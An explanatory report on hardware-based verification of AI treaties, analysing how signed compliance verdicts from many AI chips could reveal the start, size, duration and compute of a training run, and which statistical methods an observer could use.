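# What the combined compliance reports of many AI chips reveal about a training run

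## What do the chips report, and what could the reports give away?

Chip-based verification is a proposed way of checking whether states keep an agreement about artificial intelligence. A training run is one continuous effort to train an AI model, and for a large model it usually uses many chips working in step. The chips (also called accelerators) are processors, such as data-centre GPUs, built for the arithmetic of AI training and use. Under the proposals, each chip would issue short signed statements that its use has followed the agreed rules. The reporting state is the party whose chips are being checked, and its fleet is all the chips it must account for. The verifier, which could be a rival government or an international body, receives the statements and judges compliance.

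One such statement reveals almost nothing of interest. But 100,000 chips reporting every week would produce more than five million statements a year, and if thousands of chips changed what they reported in the same week, the verifier might learn that a large training run had begun, roughly how big it was and where. A state may want to keep those facts secret even when the run breaks no rule, but a design that hides lawful runs from the verifier may also hide forbidden ones.

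No treaty of this kind exists. The Washington summit of September 2026 ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*. The United States and China did agree to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In November the two presidents also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That pledge involves no checks on chips or training.

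### From inspections to signed verdicts

Shavit (2023) proposed an early detailed design in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, whose title refers to a language model DeepMind had trained the year before. Each chip's firmware, its built-in low-level software, would occasionally save a copy of whatever part of the model's weights was in the chip's memory. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, so the copies would serve as a fingerprint of the training. The developer would keep a transcript of each run, with its data, settings and intermediate weights. Inspectors would read the saved copies from a random sample of chips, and they and the developer would then verify that retraining from the transcript would very probably have led to the same weights. Chip-producing countries would track the supply of chips so that nobody could stockpile them secretly.

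Shavit called the two parties the Prover and the Verifier. He assumed that the Prover may gain from breaking the rules but will break them only if it can still appear compliant, an assumption that suits treaties well. He also wanted the system to protect the Prover's secrets, which he listed as a run's weights, training data and settings. The Verifier was supposed to be able to find out, among other things, how much computing a run used. Inspectors would look back over a few months of activity on a sample of chips, so they would have no running record of the whole fleet.

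Later work moved more of the checking onto the chip itself. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposed a security system called flexHEG. Co-author David Dalrymple's original idea was more self-contained than the version the paper recommends. Each device would have enforced the rules entirely by itself and sent no messages to any authority, so there would have been no reports to study. No authority would have needed to know who owned a chip or where it was.

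Petrie and colleagues concluded that the first versions could not work that way. Malicious intent is not a technical property that a chip can detect, many safety properties are hard to define precisely enough for an automatic check, and nobody could justify trusting a device so completely without long experience of using it. Early versions would therefore have to send some information to an authority. They would also need occasional physical inspections, which require a register of chip owners and locations. The register also helps a reader interpret the reports.

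### One verdict, step by step

In the flexHEG design, each AI chip sits in a tamper-proof enclosure with its memory and a guarantee processor, a small secure processor that observes how the chip is used. Everything that enters or leaves the chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can also read part of the chip's internal state. Several chips could share one enclosure and guarantee processor, and one statement would then cover all of them.

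A treaty might forbid training runs above a certain size, usually measured in total FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. As a chip works, its guarantee processor counts the operations that have gone into each intermediate result. When the chip sends that result to another chip, it includes the count as a signed "receipt". Each chip also receives receipts from others, so the counts add up across the whole cluster. If devices A, B and C have contributed X, Y and Z FLOP to some result, a higher-level receipt can show only the sum X + Y + Z, without each device's contribution. It can also leave out the sum and show only that it is below a limit L.

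The guarantee processor then checks its records against the rules and produces a verdict, a short signed statement of whether the chip has followed them over a period. Petrie and colleagues offer a minimal sample wording: up to a given time, the use of these devices has always complied with a given ruleset. The guarantee processor signs the verdict with a private key, a secret number that never leaves the enclosure. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this device produced the verdict and that nobody has altered it since. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit wipes the key and may also blow microscopic fuses that permanently ruin the chip. The chip's owner passes the signed verdict to the verifier, who checks the signature and files the verdict.

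That leaves the verifier with an identity, a time, the name of a ruleset and a yes or no. If the agreement is working, the answer is nearly always yes, so it carries little information. By the standard measure in information theory, an answer that is "yes" 999 times in 1,000 carries about 0.011 bits on average, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss.

If every chip in a fleet always reported "compliant", and every report arrived, the reports would reveal nothing, however many chips there were. Reports can leak information only if they vary, and the flexHEG proposal allows plenty of variation. The owner of chips that run physics simulations could prove that they did no AI work in a given month. A guarantee processor could certify that its chip had been idle or offline. Very large training runs might need a licence, while chips in small clusters might run without one under a simple baseline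 ruleset.

Much of this variety serves compute accounting, which means showing that too little chip time is unexplained for a forbidden run to have taken place. A state can prove it has not trained an oversized model by accounting for what all its chips did instead, until the explained work adds up to the fleet's full capacity. This is probably the most useful thing the reports could do for a treaty. It also creates a privacy risk, because each label that explains a chip's time may change when the chip gets a new job.

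### Four facts a state might guard

Petrie and colleagues observe that checks that depend on extensive openness could compromise national security and speed the transfer of technology to a competitor. For a single lawful run, the four facts that matter most here are its start date, size, duration and location.

A rival that knows the start date could begin a run of its own, or step up its spying while the weights are still being trained. Petrie and colleagues describe a worse case, in which a leading state uses AI to speed up its own AI research and pulls far ahead, and other states consider military action to prevent this. To a government with that fear, news that a very large run began last week would mean it has limited time to act.

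Shavit pointed out that total training compute has proved to be an indicator of what a model can do, so a rival who knows it can guess at the quality of an unannounced model. Petrie and colleagues treat the exact figure as something to protect. Their example of a privacy-preserving claim is that a model was trained with less than a given number of FLOP, with the true number withheld.

Duration is less obviously sensitive, but it is half of the sum, since the same chips do twice the work in twice the time. It also lets a rival estimate when the model will be ready, and a run that stops after nine days when the previous one lasted ninety suggests that something went wrong. Place matters for sabotage and theft. Large data centres are hard to conceal, so their existence is seldom the secret. Which of them holds the important run this month may well be. (Checks on the location of chips are a separate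 mechanism with leaks of their own.)

How much of this would still be secret depends on the treaty. Shavit listed a duty to report large training runs among the rules his system could support, and Petrie and colleagues mention devices that would require several states to approve a big run. Under rules like those, the verifier learns a good deal openly and in advance. Leaks are a bigger problem under a treaty that sets a ceiling and leaves everything below it private, because a run at 80% of the limit is then lawful, strategically important and meant to stay secret.

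### When harmless items add up

Governments have long known that harmless pieces of information can reveal a secret when combined. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets out how US agencies classify information. Under section 1.7(e), officials may classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it reveals an additional association or relationship. That relationship must itself meet the standards for classification, and the separate items must not already reveal it.

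The order appears to be still in force in December 2026. No replacement has come to light, and NASA's version of the rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Compilation* (2013), was still in effect in spring 2025. The order's predecessor contained the same provision. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quoted it, along with an instruction to US Navy classifiers to consider classification by compilation because Navy systems transmit and store so much data.

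Chip reports fit the rule closely. If one chip's verdict changes from "no AI work" one week to "AI work within the rules" the next, no official would bother to classify that change. But if 20,000 chips make the same switch in the same week, the shared timing is an additional relationship that no single verdict contains, and it points to the start of a training run.

A chapter in the online archive of FAS describes an old objection to classifying compilations, which is that an adversary who can obtain the separate items can combine them itself, so classifying the collection protects nothing. The chapter allows for many exceptions, but a chip treaty would not be one of them, because the verifier would receive every item under the treaty. Classifying the compilation would bind only the reporting state's own officials. Protecting the information would therefore require changing what the verdicts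 contain or how they reach the verifier.

### What the observer has to work with

The observer who matters, then, is the verifier, or someone who has stolen the verifier's records. Ordinary encryption doesn't protect against either, because it only keeps out eavesdroppers while the messages travel, and the verifier is meant to read them. The observer also knows how the devices work, because Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be open source so that every party can trust it.

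We assume that this observer only reads the reports. It does not query or tamper with the chips, and it has no satellite pictures or electricity bills to compare with the reports. Petrie and colleagues don't specify a reporting schedule, so we also assume that every chip reports at fixed times, say at midnight each Sunday, whether it has been busy or idle, which means the sending time of a single report reveals nothing. If chips instead reported whenever they finished a job, the arrival times alone would reveal a great deal.

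The remaining sources of information are the content of the reports and the list of chips that sent them. A joint status change occurs when many chips change what they report, or stop reporting, in the same period, as happens when one training run starts using them all together. A fixed schedule makes missing reports easier to notice, since the observer knows which reports should have come. Some joint changes have causes unrelated to training. Petrie and colleagues suggest that guarantee processors might have to install new firmware every three months or else block their chips, and a failed update could stop half a fleet from reporting.

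The interval between reports limits what the observer can learn. Weekly verdicts can date the start of a run to within a week, quarterly ones only to within a quarter. A reporting state might therefore ask for long intervals, but a treaty can allow only so much delay. In a simple game-theoretic model that Petrie and colleagues describe, an agreement can hold only if its members catch a cheating member before its chance of winning the race rises above roughly 75%. The members must also believe that uncoordinated development carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and must not value winning too much more than the existing balance of power. These thresholds are rough, but longer intervals clearly give a forbidden run more of a lead, even as they help hide when a lawful run started.

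The verifier could ignore joint changes if guarantee processors were perfect, because a forbidden run would produce verdicts of "not compliant". But Petrie and colleagues accept that early versions may have to compromise on security, and that flaws will turn up after the devices are in use. A state that had secretly defeated the processors in one data centre could have thousands of chips sign false verdicts, and an unexplained joint change might then be the only evidence of the run in the reports. A careful cheat would try to prevent such a change by keeping the false verdicts steady, so the verifier could never rely on finding one. The verifier would still have reason to object to any design that removed joint changes from everyone's reports.

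## Why do thousands of chips change status together?

Thousands of chips change status together because developers divide the training of a large model among them and run them in step. A single chip can't hold a large model or get through the training data in useful time. The chips start together, usually halt together when something breaks, and stop together when training ends.

### One training step

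*LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) briefly describes several ways of dividing the work, which large runs combine. Tensor parallelism splits single calculations among chips, usually within one server. Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a few of the model's layers, and the chips pass partial results from one to the next. Data parallelism makes several copies of the whole model and feeds each copy different data.

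In each training step, every copy of the model processes its batch of data and computes gradients, numbers that show how to adjust each weight to reduce the model's errors. Chips that hold the same part of the model in different copies then exchange their gradients, add them up and make the same adjustment. No chip can start the next step until the exchange is over. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a step at Meta takes about 20 seconds on average. At that rate, a run completes about 30,000 steps a week.

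The chips can only work as fast as the slowest one. When Meta trained Llama 3, a language model with 405 billion weights, its engineers found that a single slow chip could hold back thousands of others. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) also reports that the data centre's power use can jump or fall by tens of megawatts when all the chips wait for a data exchange at once, or when the whole job starts or stops.

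A weekly report is far too coarse to show single steps. Starts, stops and failures last longer.

### When one chip fails

A cluster's scheduler, the program that assigns chips to jobs, gives a training job all its chips at the same moment. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik et al., 2024) explains that one failed task can force the scheduler to allocate the entire job again. This is partly because the communication software typically needs a complete list of members when it starts, and it can't drop one later. If a chip dies, the others wait for its result until a timer runs out, and then the whole job restarts.

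Checkpoints keep a failure from wasting the whole run. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, the training algorithm's running figures, and the run's place in the data. After a failure, the operator replaces the faulty machine, the chips reconnect and load the latest checkpoint, and the job repeats the lost steps. *FailBench* (2026) still described this as the common approach in October 2026.

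A training job needs to save often enough to limit the work lost in a failure, without spending too much time on saving. Kokolis and colleagues give a classic approximation for the best interval between saves, √(2 × w × M), where w is the time one save takes and M is the average time between failures. If a save takes 5 minutes and failures come every 108 minutes on average, the job should save about every 33 minutes.

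Restarts get slower as clusters grow. Salpekar and colleagues found that reconnecting took 17 seconds with 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first step after a restart could take several minutes more. A full restart with 98,000 chips took up to 10 minutes.

### How often it happens

If each server fails at a steady rate r and a job uses N servers, the average time between failures is 1/(N × r), so doubling the number of servers halves that time. Kokolis and colleagues studied 11 months of data from two Meta research clusters and measured 6.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day on the larger one. At that rate, a job on 16,384 chips, with eight chips per server, would fail about 13 times a day.

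Some interruptions are deliberate. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, counted incidents in 778,135 training jobs over three months. In 17% of the incidents, engineers stopped a job to change its code or data. The table below lists the main public figures.

| Chips in the job | Average time between interruptions | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
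| about 1,000 | 9 hours | 28 runs in 10 days, including manual restarts | Wan and colleagues |
| 16,384 | 2.8 hours | 466 interruptions in 54 days | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| 16,384 | 1.8 hours | projection | Kokolis and colleagues |
| about 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, assuming eight chips per server | Salpekar and colleagues |
| 100,000 | 18 minutes | estimate | Salpekar and colleagues |
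| 131,072 | 14 minutes | projection | Kokolis and colleagues |

The Llama 3 total includes 47 planned interruptions, and the 419 unexpected ones came about every 3.1 hours. Kokolis and colleagues report that jobs on 1,024 chips ran for an average of 7.9 hours before failing, although their own failure rate implies about 29. They say smaller jobs fail less predictably, mostly because experimental use brings down several machines at once, which may explain the gap.

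The figure of 18 minutes between failures for 100,000 chips looks pessimistic, because the rate Salpekar and colleagues measured on 32,000 chips would give roughly 50 minutes. They call the 18-minute figure an estimate in one place and production data in another, and the older rate from Kokolis and colleagues gives almost exactly the same number. At either rate, a run of that size using ordinary methods would restart dozens of times a day.

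Very little of this would show up in weekly verdicts. A run like Llama 3's would be interrupted about 60 times between reports, but most interruptions would last only minutes. Meta kept the Llama 3 run doing useful training more than 90% of the time, so a report due at midnight on Sunday would seldom coincide with an outage. The observer would see the crashes only if each report included information about the whole week, such as how often the device had restarted.

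### Which events reach a verdict?

Identical verdicts show none of these events, and missing reports might show few of them. The guarantee processor is separate from the AI chip, so it could presumably keep signing reports while the training software crashes and reloads. *MoFa* (2025) distinguishes recovery of a single program, of the software environment on a machine, and of the whole job. Restarting a program needn't affect the guarantee processor. Salpekar and colleagues classified 678 interruptions on 32,000 chips and attributed only 38 to system reboots, though some other faults also led to reboots of the affected servers.

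What the reports leak therefore depends on features that designers add to them for other reasons. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the technical companion to the flexHEG overview, describes several. Before a job starts, its operator declares which devices will exchange data, and each guarantee processor looks up the others' public keys so that they can encrypt the traffic. In one version, every guarantee processor must first request permission from an outside authority. That authority would learn which devices are in the cluster before the run started, without having to infer it. In the other version, the guarantee processors use a local table of keys and send no such request.

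Petrie and Aarne's method for counting operations could add another trace. At the start of a run, the operator turns each chip off and on again to clear its memory, and the guarantee processor creates a new session identifier with its counter at zero. They don't propose putting that identifier in the verdict, but if it were included, thousands of new identifiers in the same week would mark the start of a run.

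The next table links events in a run to features that a report might have. "Documented" means that one of the two flexHEG papers describes the link, often only as an option. "Inferred" means that the link follows from how the devices or clusters work. A fresh attestation is a new signed proof of a device's identity and software, which the device might send after a reboot.

| Event | Missing report | Fresh attestation | Changed rule category | Licence or approval | Firmware update |
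|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Inferred, if a report falls due during the power cycle | Power cycle and new session documented; attestation inferred | Inferred: from "idle" to "AI work" | Documented for very large runs | None expected |
| Crash | Inferred, for the broken machine | None until it returns | None expected | None expected | None expected |
| Restart | Inferred, if machines are rebooting when a report falls due | Inferred, only for machines that reboot | None expected | Inferred, if a replacement chip needs approval | Inferred, if the operator was saving up updates |
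| Maintenance | Inferred | Inferred | None expected | Documented: a licence can require a minimum firmware version | Documented |
| Regrouping into a larger cluster | None expected | Inferred | Exemption for small clusters documented; change of label inferred | Documented, where an authority approves connections | None expected |
| End | Inferred, if the operator switches chips off | None until the next job | Inferred: from "AI work" to "idle" | Inferred: the licence lapses | Inferred, if updates were waiting |

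The events with the best-documented links to a chip's verdict are starts, regroupings and maintenance. No proposal documents a link between a crash and a verdict. Starts and regroupings also cause lasting changes. Once a chip has moved from "idle" to "AI work", every report will show "AI work" until the run ends, so an observer has many chances to notice.

Regrouping can happen in the middle of a run. Petrie and colleagues suggest that users who can prove their chips sit in small clusters, with little bandwidth to the outside, might not have to verify their work in detail. Chips that joined a large run would lose that exemption together. Wan and colleagues describe training in stages, and ByteDance gradually adds machines during the stage where the model learns to handle longer texts. One run could therefore produce several joint changes, each on a different group of chips.

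The way an operator schedules updates can also make chips change status together. ByteDance holds back non-urgent code changes until the next failure, or for 24 hours by default, and installs them during the restart. If an operator treated firmware the same way, a crash that would otherwise not show up in the compliance reports would become visible, because the whole cluster would report a new version number at once.

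### What weakens the pattern

Spare machines can greatly reduce the number of chips that change status after a crash. ByteDance keeps a pool of them on standby, already tested and loaded with software, and activates one when a working machine fails. Wan and colleagues note that very few machines change as a result and the rest continue as before. In the compliance reports, one server might stop reporting while another stops being idle. Often the operator replaces nothing. In 19 jobs on at least 9,600 chips each, retrying fixed about 23% of failures.

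Meta's newer method limits the restart to part of the cluster. Salpekar and colleagues ran 12 copies of the model on 98,000 chips in four buildings, with 8,192 chips per copy. When they deliberately stopped one copy, the other 11 resumed without it. All the chips stalled for about three minutes in total, but only one copy had to restart. The team calculated that the share of time spent on useful training would rise from 44% to 80%. If the compliance reports show restarts at all, 8,192 chips would still change status together.

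Another method avoids most restarts by having machines do overlapping work. In *SPARe*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026) give several groups of machines the same portions of data, so that if one fails, the others can cover for it. They simulated this for up to 600,000 chips. The method needs two to three times as much computation, which is a serious drawback for a state whose total operations count towards a treaty limit.

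These methods change what happens after a failure but mostly leave the start and end of a run alone. Training across loosely connected sites could also make chips start and finish less closely together. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a paper by Google researchers, splits a run into "learners", groups of chips that each train their own copy of the model without waiting for the rest. A central program collects updates from whichever learners are ready and merges them. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips, each failing about once a year, the cluster did useful work 80% of the time with eight learners, compared with 40% for one tightly coupled group, even when that group could continue with fewer chips.

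The same team tested training with chips that come and go, keeping four learners running throughout and raising the number to as many as 16 on a simulated day-night cycle. With the largest additions, training took 62% of the original time for the same total computation, and the model was about as good. An observer would find such a run hard to pick out, because its chips would join and leave on the same daily cycle as a public AI service's spare capacity. A developer could presumably also start at one site and add the others over several weeks, so that no single week showed a jump.

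Even with Decoupled DiLoCo, the chips inside one learner work in step, so a run on 100,000 chips with eight learners still has synchronised groups of 12,500. The team's real training runs only went up to 9 billion weights, while Meta's 98,000-chip test used a model with several trillion. The method's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), states that frontier training has traditionally needed identical chips in near-perfect synchronisation.

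If looser training works at the frontier, a state could make the start of a run harder to detect by adding chips gradually, without changing the verdicts. This would be true of both lawful and forbidden runs. Compute accounting would be less affected, because the state would still have to explain how the chips' time was used.

### What imitates it

Of the events that can look like a training run, fleet-wide updates are the easiest to recognise. *TrainMover* (2024) lists driver updates, urgent security patches and moving work between machines among the ordinary causes of interruptions. If a licence under a treaty required new firmware by a certain date, nearly every chip would change its version number within a short time. The verifier could allow for this because it would probably know the date and might have approved the update. Unlike a training run, an update also affects idle chips and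 chips at other sites.

A power cut stops all reports from a building at once, and every machine may produce a new attestation when it restarts. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) lists power outages and cooling failures among the external causes of training disruptions, but gives no rates for them. If the reports include rule categories, a short outage should be easy to tell from a new run, because most chips would return to the work they were doing before.

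On a shared cluster, one job's crashes can also interrupt other jobs. On one of the Meta clusters that Kokolis and colleagues studied, a job on 1,024 chips crashed and went back into the queue 35 times. Because it had priority, it pushed other jobs off their chips 548 times, and those interruptions affected over 7,000 chips. If the chips had reported detailed status labels, many outside the job might have changed theirs. An observer who attributed all these changes to one run would have overestimated its size several times over.

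Large inference services, which run finished models for users, are probably the hardest to distinguish from training runs. Their chips don't have to synchronize with thousands of others, so a fault in one place leaves most of the service running. But when a company launches a new model, it may move thousands of chips from other work to serving it within days. If the reports label both training and inference "AI work within the rules", the launch looks like the start of a training run. There seem to be no published counts of how often companies move chips this way.

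A developer could also exploit this resemblance to cheat. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer who claims that 80% of a data centre serves users and 20% trains models, while the whole site is working on one training run. They propose detecting this with the count of operations that passes from chip to chip in the signed receipts. That count can stay within the guarantee processors, so the check could expose a false label without requiring an honest state to report anything more.

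## How could an observer work out when a run began and how big it is?

An observer could estimate when a run began and how big it is mostly by counting the chips that change status each hour. If the observer knows the usual number, an hour with far more changes suggests when the run began, and the surplus gives a rough count of the chips in it. The example below uses illustrative numbers, not data from a real fleet.

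| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in the fleet | N | 200,000 |
| Chips in the training run | k | 50,000 |
| Length of the run | T | 90 days (2,160 hours) |
| Chance that a chip's report changes in any one hour for unrelated reasons | p | 0.1% |
| Chance that a chip in the run visibly changes at a given event | q | 1% at the start, 10% at each interruption |
| Interruptions that stop the whole run | M | 400 |

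The chips in the example report every hour, which is probably more often than a treaty would require. The figure of 400 interruptions is somewhat low. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a run on only 6,144 chips that had to recover 103 times in 22 days. The values of q are the least well-supported part of the example, since no published design links a crash to a chip's verdict. If all the verdicts were identical, q would be zero.

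### Spotting the start

In an ordinary hour, about N × p = 200 chips change status for unrelated reasons, such as a fault or a repair. If the chips change independently of one another, the standard deviation of this hourly count is √(Np(1 − p)), or about 14. In roughly two hours out of three, there would then be between 186 and 214 changes.

When the run starts, each of its 50,000 chips has a 1% chance of showing a change. That adds about 500 changes, which raises the count from about 200 to about 700. The new count is 35 standard deviations above normal, which would essentially never happen by chance.

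The general condition for noticing a start is:

kq > 5√(Np)

The left side is the number of extra changes that the run causes. The right side is five times the normal variation, without the factor 1 − p, which is almost exactly 1. In the example, the right side is 71. If 1% of a run's chips show the start, the observer can detect any run of more than about 7,100 chips. A run of 50,000 chips would be detectable even if only one chip in 700 showed the start.

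The formula is the same for lawful and forbidden runs, so a design that makes q small enough to hide the start of a lawful run on 50,000 chips also hides the start of a forbidden run of that size whose chips sign false verdicts. Owning a bigger fleet gives a state little cover, because having four times as many chips only doubles the normal variation and raises the smallest detectable run from 7,100 chips to about 14,100.

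The threshold is five standard deviations because hourly reports create 8,760 chances a year for a false alarm. Padmanabhan, Schulman and colleagues, in *How to find correlated Internet failures*, use a similar test to find home Internet connections that fail together. They assume that connections fail independently, calculate how likely each number of simultaneous failures would be, and infer a shared cause when that probability is below 0.01%. For the example fleet, their threshold would be about 255 changes in an hour. It would cause nearly one false alarm a year, whereas five standard deviations would cause about one a century.

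The observer also needs p. Padmanabhan and colleagues estimate it by dividing the number of failures by the number of observations, and they accept the estimate only if the number of observations times p(1 − p) is at least 10. The example fleet meets this condition within an hour, because 200,000 reports give a value of about 200. Padmanabhan and colleagues also point out that the choice of group matters. If the observer knows which 60,000 chips share a site and tests that site alone, the threshold falls from 71 extra changes to 39.

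### Slow starts and faint traces

Change-point detection means finding when a stream of data begins to behave differently. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) surveys its methods. The simplest is the Shewhart chart, which factories have long used for quality control. It compares only the newest observation with a threshold. That is enough to catch a jump from 200 changes to 700, but it ignores any evidence from earlier hours.

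The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, keeps a running score. For each new count X, it calculates ℓ(X), the logarithm of how much more likely that count would be after the change than before it. It adds this to the score and resets the score to zero whenever the total goes negative:

W(now) = max(0, W(before) + ℓ(X))

Before the change, ℓ is negative on average, so the score stays near zero. Afterwards, ℓ is positive on average and the score climbs until it crosses a threshold. In an example from Xie and colleagues, the average of the data rises by a tenth of a standard deviation, too little to see on a graph, and CUSUM detects it after 60 observations. Halving the threshold would have sped up detection but also set off a false alarm long before the change.

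Suppose that being in the run had a slight but lasting effect, raising each chip's hourly chance of a change from 0.10% to 0.11%. The fleet would produce five extra changes an hour, about a third of a standard deviation. Xie and colleagues approximate the delay before detection as |ln α| / D, where α is the acceptable rate of false alarms and D is the average rise in the score per observation after the change. If the observer accepts one false alarm a year, |ln α| is about 9.1. D is about 5² / (2 × 200) = 0.0625, so detection would take roughly 145 hours, or six days. The observer could then date the start of the run by finding when the score began to climb.

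A developer could try to avoid detection by adding chips gradually. If the 50,000 chips joined evenly over 30 days and joining changed the reports of 1% of them, the run would add less than one change an hour. Over the month, it would add 500 changes to a total of 144,000 that varies by about 380, too few for any method to detect reliably. But if every chip had to change its label from "idle" to "AI work", q would be close to 1 and the fleet would show about 69 extra changes an hour. CUSUM would then detect the run within the first few hours.

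Sometimes only a few chips' reports change, but the change lasts. *Higher-criticism for sparse multi-stream change-point detection* (Gong, Kipnis and Xie, 2024) describes a method for this case. It tests each chip's stream of reports separately and calculates a P-value, the probability that an unchanged stream would look at least that unusual. It then checks whether the collection has too many small P-values. Among 200,000 unchanged chips, about 20 should have a P-value below 1 in 10,000. If 80 do, something has probably changed, and the chips with the smallest P-values are the most likely to be part of the run.

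That paper's theory covers changes that affect fewer than about √N streams, or roughly 450 chips in the example. Large runs use many more chips, so the method would matter mainly when q is tiny. The proofs also assume that streams are independent, although Gong and colleagues expect the method to tolerate mild dependence.

### Counting the chips

To estimate the size of the run, the observer divides the surplus by q. In the example, this gives 500 / 0.01 = 50,000 chips. The surplus is uncertain because the number of unrelated changes varies, with a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 200, and so does the number of the run's chips that show the start, with a variance of kq(1 − q) = 495. The variances add up to 695, so the standard deviation of the surplus is √695, or about 26 changes. Dividing by q gives an error of about 2,600 chips, or 5%.

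This only works if the observer knows q. If q could be anywhere from 0.5% to 2%, the same 500 changes could come from anywhere between 25,000 and 100,000 chips. An observer might learn q from its own chips, if the treaty requires both sides to use the same devices, or from an earlier run whose size the developer announced.

An observer can also estimate the run's size the way biologists count the fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, release them, and see what share of the next catch has marks. In the example, an interruption makes about 5,000 of the run's chips change status. About 5,000 change at the next interruption, and about 500 of those also changed the first time. That overlap is a tenth of the first group, so q must be about 10% and the run must have about 50,000 chips. One pair of interruptions gives the size to within about 4%, and 400 interruptions would give a far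 more precise estimate.

The overlap method needs reports that identify each chip, since a total can't show which chips changed twice. It also assumes that all the run's chips are equally likely to show an interruption. If some chips are much more likely to show one than others, the same chips tend to appear repeatedly, so the overlap is too large and the observer underestimates the run's size.

### Finding which chips belong

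Repeated interruptions also show which chips belong to the run. Over the 90 days, two chips in the run both change in the same hour 400 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 4 times on average. Two chips outside it do so only by coincidence, 2,160 × 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.002 times on average. An observer could check the fleet's roughly 20 billion pairs of chips and link every pair that shares at least four changes.

| Pair | Number of pairs | Average shared changes | Pairs sharing four or more |
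|---|---|---|---|
| Both in the run | 1.25 billion | 4 | about 710 million |
| One in the run, one outside | 7.5 billion | 0.04 | about 950 |
| Both outside | 11.25 billion | 0.002 | about 0.01 |

Nearly all the false links connect a member to an outsider. Interruptions make a member change status about 40 times, which gives outsiders more chances to match it by coincidence. But the false links involve only about 200 of the 150,000 outsiders, and those chips typically have a handful of links each. A member has thousands, even though 43% of member pairs miss the cut-off, so the observer can discard the chips with few links.

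Heidemann, Pradkin and Nisar (2018), in *Back Out*, group parts of the Internet similarly, by linking pairs of networks that fail and recover together and treating each connected set as a cluster with a probable common point of failure. Their rule is stricter, because two networks must share about 90% of the changes seen in either one. That suits a broken cable, which cuts off everything behind it. In the example, two members have about 80 changes between them and share only four, or 5%, so the 90% rule would miss the run. The observer would have to choose a rule that fits how visible the interruptions are.

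The computing would be easy. Heidemann and colleagues processed three months of data on 4 million network blocks in a few days on a cluster with 220 processor cores. A fleet of 200,000 chips has only about 1/400 as many pairs.

If the observer already knows that all the bursts belong to one run, an even simpler test is to count the chips that appear in more than ten of the 400 bursts. On average, a member appears in about 40 and an outsider in fewer than one, so this test would almost certainly classify every chip in the fleet correctly.

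Weekly reports would not necessarily prevent this. Suppose each report records only whether the chip's status changed at any time that week. A chip in the run would report a change in about 96% of weeks, because the run is interrupted about 31 times a week. A chip outside the run would report one in about 15% of weeks. After 13 reports, an observer who classed every chip with at least nine positive weeks as part of the run would misclassify fewer than ten chips in the whole fleet. A weekly report that gave only the chip's status at midnight on Sunday would reveal much less, so the period a report covers can matter more than how often the chip sends it.

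### From chips to FLOP

Once the observer has the number of chips and the dates, it can estimate the run's total FLOP. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, give the formula:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Peak speed is the number of operations per second that the manufacturer lists for the chip. Utilisation is the share of that speed that the training actually achieves, since chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Nvidia's H100 has a peak speed of nearly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. Assuming 40% utilisation, the run in the example would use:

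50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

For comparison, the EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that the research group Epoch AI estimated was trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

The observer also needs an end date. If nothing visibly changes when the run ends, the observer can infer the date from when the interruptions stop. In the example, they come every 5.4 hours on average, so two days without any would be strong evidence that the run had finished, though it might only have paused. During Reflection AI's 22-day run, the company used the cluster for other purposes for a total of 1.7 days.

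Utilisation is harder to determine. Erben and colleagues put the usual range at 20% to 60%, which would mean the example run used between 0.8 and 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's guide *Estimation* gives a narrower typical range of 30% to 50% for large runs. When utilisation is the only unknown, Epoch AI classes its estimates as probably correct to within a factor of three. The 5% error in the number of chips is much smaller.

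Assuming a standard utilisation rate would have led to a large overestimate of the compute used in the Reflection AI run. The run used 6,144 chips, each with a peak speed of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. An observer who knew this and the run's dates, and assumed 40% utilisation, would have estimated 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the EU threshold. But utilisation averaged 18%, partly because the chips took about half an hour to get back to near full speed after each restart. Only 77% of the time went on work that the developer kept.

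The true amount of computation was about a third of the estimate. Erben and colleagues describe a way to check such an estimate: multiply the number of weights active at each step by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data, and then by six. For 23.4 billion active weights and 23.8 trillion tokens, this gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP). An observer who sees only chip reports can't make that check until the developer publishes the weight and token counts.

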